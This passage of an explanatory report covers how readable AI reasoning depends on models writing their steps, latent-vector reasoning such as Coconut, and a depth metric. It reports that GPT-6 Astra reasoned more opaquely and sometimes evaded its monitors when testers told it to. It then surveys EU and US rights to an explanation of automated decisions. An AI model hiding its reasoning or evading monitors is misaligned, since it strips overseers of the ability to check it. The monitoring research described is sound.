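The maze experiment is weaker evidence about commercial models, which learn from large amounts of human writing before they learn to reason. Korbak and colleagues base their confidence in the text on that early training, which the maze models lacked. But their argument shows only that some information must pass through the text, which Kambhampati's group could accept. The two groups disagree about whether the words carry that information in their ordinary sense, and this has to be tested separately for each model.

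In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on three open-weight reasoning models. In a study of security flaws, measurements inside the networks gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behaviour. Yet a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In a study that used hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the networks could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Monitoring a behaviour and finding its cause are therefore separate tasks, and people can make progress on one while failing at the other.

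### Searching without words

A model could also stop using words for its intermediate results. Inside the network, each token is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. When an ordinary model finishes a pass through its layers, it converts the last vector into a single token and discards the rest of the information. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a method, Coconut, that skips this conversion. The model uses the vector as its next input and returns to words only for the answer. Such a model could complete the 300-step task in five passes without writing down any intermediate result.

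One vector can also represent several possible next steps at once. For example, a model might need to find the exit from a building in which room A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The exit is in F. A model that reasons in words might write that it tried B, then D and E, found nothing, went back, and tried C and then F. A model that uses Coconut can hold both B and C in its first vector, perhaps with a weight of 0.6 on B and 0.4 on C, and D, E, F and G in its second. It has then searched every branch without listing them in text.

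Pruning would also look different. If the weight on B's rooms shrinks to almost nothing, the model has in effect dropped that branch without recording a decision or a reason. As with the history table in a chess program, the information is all still there, but nobody can read it directly.

In Hao and colleagues' tests on a small language model, Coconut did better than written reasoning on puzzles that required planning a route through a network of facts, and it used fewer steps. It did worse on school arithmetic. The researchers could partly see the search by making the model return to words early and checking the probability it assigned to each possible next step. This works when the options are already known, as in a puzzle with named rooms, but it would be much harder with a model planning a software project.

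Researchers have since developed methods that translate a network's vectors into sentences. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* would not count such a translation as readable reasoning if developers had strongly optimised it to hold information about the vectors. That optimisation could make the words lose their ordinary meaning.

Redwood's paper proposes a way to compare designs, building on work at Google DeepMind. It counts the longest chain of operations a system can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. For a standard Transformer this is roughly

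layers × (4 log₂ v + log₂ t + 17)

where v is the length of the vectors, t is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 65,536 tokens of text, this gives 60 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,860.

| Design | Operations between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard, 60 layers | 4,860 |
| The same layers, run twice for each token | 9,720 |
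| A hundred Coconut steps in a row | 486,000 |

According to Redwood, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, whereas a test of the finished model has to wait until training ends. But the figure measures only how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, which may be more than it actually does. It also doesn't reflect training that makes the written text harder to read.

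### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which uses a modest form of the second design. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes information from later layers back to earlier ones before the model writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while needing less memory. In the 300-step example, if all 60 layers ran twice, the model would have to write two intermediate results instead of four. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that some researchers saw this as a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

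Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results in the table, which include tests by the UK AI Security Institute, all come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of them as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its reasoning as instructed, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
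| Controls its reasoning as instructed (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row measures problems by how long they take a person. The UK institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider variety of tasks and found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had previously expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

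The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by its monitors when testers told it to, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

The cause of the decline is disputed. Korbak, who by then worked at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence, and said the company had not put direct pressure on the reasoning or harmed it by changing the architecture. Pachocki said that the longest chain of calculation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. However, Redwood points out that doubling the depth by looping equals years of ordinary growth, and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the fall is too large to be explained by a gain in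 capability alone. It also notes that the early 2026 study found that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, whereas Astra had more of this training and more control.

OpenAI knows how many times Astra runs its layers and could train a similar model without the loop to see what difference the loop makes. Outsiders can't do this. If capability is the main cause, the problem will be harder to fix, because every developer will face it as its models improve.

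### What developers have promised

Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote three days after Astra's release that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives several reasons. Models have become better at working without text and at manipulating their own reasoning. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the rest of the text free from training pressure.

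The essay says OpenAI has "strived to maintain" a rule of leaving the reasoning itself unsupervised. Guan and colleagues describe the policy more loosely, as an aim to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the text. In April 2026 they also promised that OpenAI would publish monitorability results in the system cards of its leading reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI added results to the cards of four older models and released most of its test data so that other companies could report comparable figures. This is close to what the 2025 paper requested. OpenAI kept the promise with Astra, even though the results were unfavourable.

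The paper's request that developers act on the results is harder to check. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, Pachocki said at Astra's launch that OpenAI would not accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would hold off building larger systems until it regained confidence. Without a stated level, OpenAI is left to judge for itself whether it has kept this pledge. It released Astra despite the decline, citing tests in which Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program", but also says it needs ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

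Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the 2025 paper's lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, and their co-author Jasmine Wang. All three had joined the company after writing it. Korbak said he believed he had lost his job for warning that AI reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI and its competitors not to reduce monitorability further while the companies still depend on it for safety. OpenAI agreed in its reply that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports.

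On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA had already signed a broader, voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its terms: internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by the board. A company could meet all four with a model that reasons entirely in vectors, if it could monitor the model some other way.

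*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes more specific reporting. It lists five conditions that monitoring depends on. The first is that written reasoning exists and that the model needs it for complex work. Developers would publish an indicator for each condition, using the best measurement method available at the time. Redwood also wants companies to disclose the depth of their models.

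On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that will soon let four independent assessors check some of its claims. In September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access equal to an employee's. The agreements fall short of that, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will test is that a model working against its developers would reveal this in its reasoning. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

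## Legal rights to an explanation of an automated decision

AI companies' promises about their models' written reasoning are voluntary, but a company that uses a program to refuse somebody a loan or a job may have a legal duty to explain the decision. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data about them, and the AI Act of 2024. How much these laws help someone inspect the options a program discarded depends on what the company must record as well as what it must tell people.

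### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In one Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy.

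Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although CK had received no new information. CK went back to court. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit standing, so it was hard to see how it could have led to the refusal.

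The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With all this, CK could have recalculated her score to check it and compared it with other people's.

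In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form she could understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. Davis had made a similar point about explaining a chess program by listing the movements of data inside the computer.

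The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that describes a calculation other than the one used. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the score it had sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

The Court wanted explanations that people could use to contest a decision, as the GDPR also entitles them to do. For a credit profile, it suggested that telling the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough. This answers a why-not question, and a company can find the answer by rerunning its program with altered data, much as Krarup and colleagues reran planners. The answer is reliable only if the company still has the original data and the version of the program it used.

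Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a trade secret. The Court found that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in each case how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to examine the formula even when the customer gets only a summary.

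### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Many of its rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, or helping the deployer monitor how it runs. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects.

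Article 12 lists specific records only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, who verified the results, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". They need not log faces that matched nobody. This makes sense for a police watchlist, where a match gets a person into trouble and storing every passer-by's face would be a worse intrusion. The same rule would suit hiring poorly, because the people who lose out there are those who didn't match.

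CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard from a European standards body, interprets Article 12's traceability requirement to mean that logs should let an authority or the provider verify that a system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. A log could do this without containing any rejected applicant's score. But the draft counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a provider could choose to log every applicant who failed to advance.

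The European Commission's *Article 13* text covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output, and the instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If the system runs on a language model and the developer withholds the model's reasoning, the deployer can't get that reasoning from the instructions.

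Only the European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This can include cases where a person made the final decision, which the GDPR right may not cover. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation, as the European consumer organisation BEUC notes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

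None of the three articles mentions options that a system considered and dropped. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does put systems "based on search and optimisation" in the same category as expert systems for authorising the bodies that assess AI. But Article 12 requires no extra records from search-based systems.

### When the duties begin

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the AI Act's duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment among the affected uses.

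| Article | Duty | Applies to hiring systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

For high-risk AI in certain regulated products, Articles 12 and 13 apply from 2 August 2028.

Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right to an explanation under Article 86 would begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change that date, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it until December 2027.

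If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules take effect, most of the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules as long as nobody significantly redesigns it, unless it is intended for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

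### An applicant cut at the first stage

Suppose an employer uses beam search to choose among 1,000 job applicants. A program scores every CV and keeps the top 200 applicants, scores their written answers and keeps 40, then scores a test and chooses 10 to meet a recruiter.

At the first stage, the program gives 4 points for each year of experience, up to ten years, and 12 points for each of five skills in the job advertisement. One applicant gets 56 points, 20 for five years of experience and 36 for three skills. The applicant in 200th place has 64. The employer rejects the applicant with 56, and she asks why.

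The program made the first cut without human involvement, and the GDPR gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of the decisions it covers. The applicant can therefore ask which of her data the program used and how. A useful answer would be that either a fourth skill or three more years of experience would have raised her score to 68 and put her through. If her CV lists "accounts" and the program was looking for "bookkeeping", this answer would let her point out the mistake.

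| Rule | What it would give her |
|---|---|
| GDPR | The data the employer holds about her, including her score if the employer kept it, and an explanation of how the program reached the result |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Nothing directly. The log may contain her score, but the article doesn't specifically require it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Nothing directly. The employer gets instructions that should help it interpret the scores |
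| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision, if the GDPR right doesn't apply, for example because a recruiter made the decision |

Now suppose the program saved only the scores of the 200 applicants it kept. The lowest was 64, so her score was no higher than that, but she can't tell whether she missed by one point or by forty. The employer can score her again if it has kept her CV and the same version of the program. If it has deleted the CV, it can describe its general method but can't show how the method applied to her, and a right of access won't get her a score that no longer exists.

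She has no scores for the second and third stages. This is the only one of the four kinds of loss in a search that a complete log can't prevent. The employer doesn't know whether her written answers would have made up for her CV. It could have found out by scoring everyone's answers, but that would have taken five times as much work at the second stage, and none of the European rules requires it. The 8-point gap explains why the program dropped her, but it doesn't show that she would have done the job worse than the people it kept.

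At 100 bytes each, records of the first-stage scores for the 800 rejected applicants would take up only 80 kilobytes. Privacy is a better reason than storage space to delete them, because the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. An employer could meet that requirement and still be able to explain its decisions by keeping the scores long enough to deal with complaints and then deleting them.

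### The reasons a US lender must give

US law is more specific about what a lender must tell an applicant it refuses. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for the reasons. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the real ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

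The commentary suggests, among other methods, finding the principal reasons in a scoring system by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Regulation B doesn't cover hiring, but the same method would work for the rejected job applicant. Suppose the people just above the cut-off averaged 17 points for experience and 49 for skills. She would be 3 points above them on experience and 13 below on skills, so the principal reason would be that she had too few of the listed skills.

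She learns less from this than from the answer the Court of Justice suggested, because it doesn't show how many more skills would have been enough. But a lender has to give the reasons, or offer to, without waiting for the borrower to ask. A European has to know about the right of access or Article 86 to use either. BEUC wants EU guidelines to encourage companies to explain significant decisions without a request.

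### Paperwork or something to contest

Companies can appear to comply with such duties by providing documents that explain nothing. Dun & Bradstreet's answer about "equal weighting" is one example. The employer could likewise send all 800 rejected applicants a letter saying that a program had compared their CVs with the advertisement and that theirs were not among the closest matches. The letter would describe the program's role and, arguably, the main element of the decision, but none of the applicants could use it to find a mistake because it would be equally true of them all.

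BEUC warns that, without clear guidelines, Article 86 risks becoming "a purely formal obligation". According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect will probably be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

National courts have already asked the Court of Justice how far Article 86 extends. In *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Sofia court asked whether the article entitles a mobile phone customer to know how the company produced its automated invoices. EU Law Radar also lists the question of whether it is enough for an expert to have verified an AI system's result using their own professional skills and experience. If it is, a person could learn that an expert agreed with the result without learning how the program had reached it.

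Defenders of these rights reply that nobody can contest a decision without knowing what to dispute. BEUC quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that people can use a right to correct errors only if they can see the errors, and a right against discrimination only if they can see which factors affected the decision. In the hiring example, the rejected applicant could challenge the missing fourth skill only if the employer could tell her how many skills the program had found.

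Records can also help people who don't understand them, because somebody else can examine them on their behalf. An investigator who had the CVs and scores of all 1,000 applicants could test whether the program overlooks skills more often in the CVs of people who trained abroad, but couldn't see whom it had wrongly dropped if the employer had kept records of only the 200 it selected. The investigator therefore most needs the rejected applicants' records, which the AI Act doesn't specifically require employers to keep.

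The Digital Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and keep data needed for an investigation. But an order to keep data cannot recover a score that a program already deleted when it dropped an applicant.
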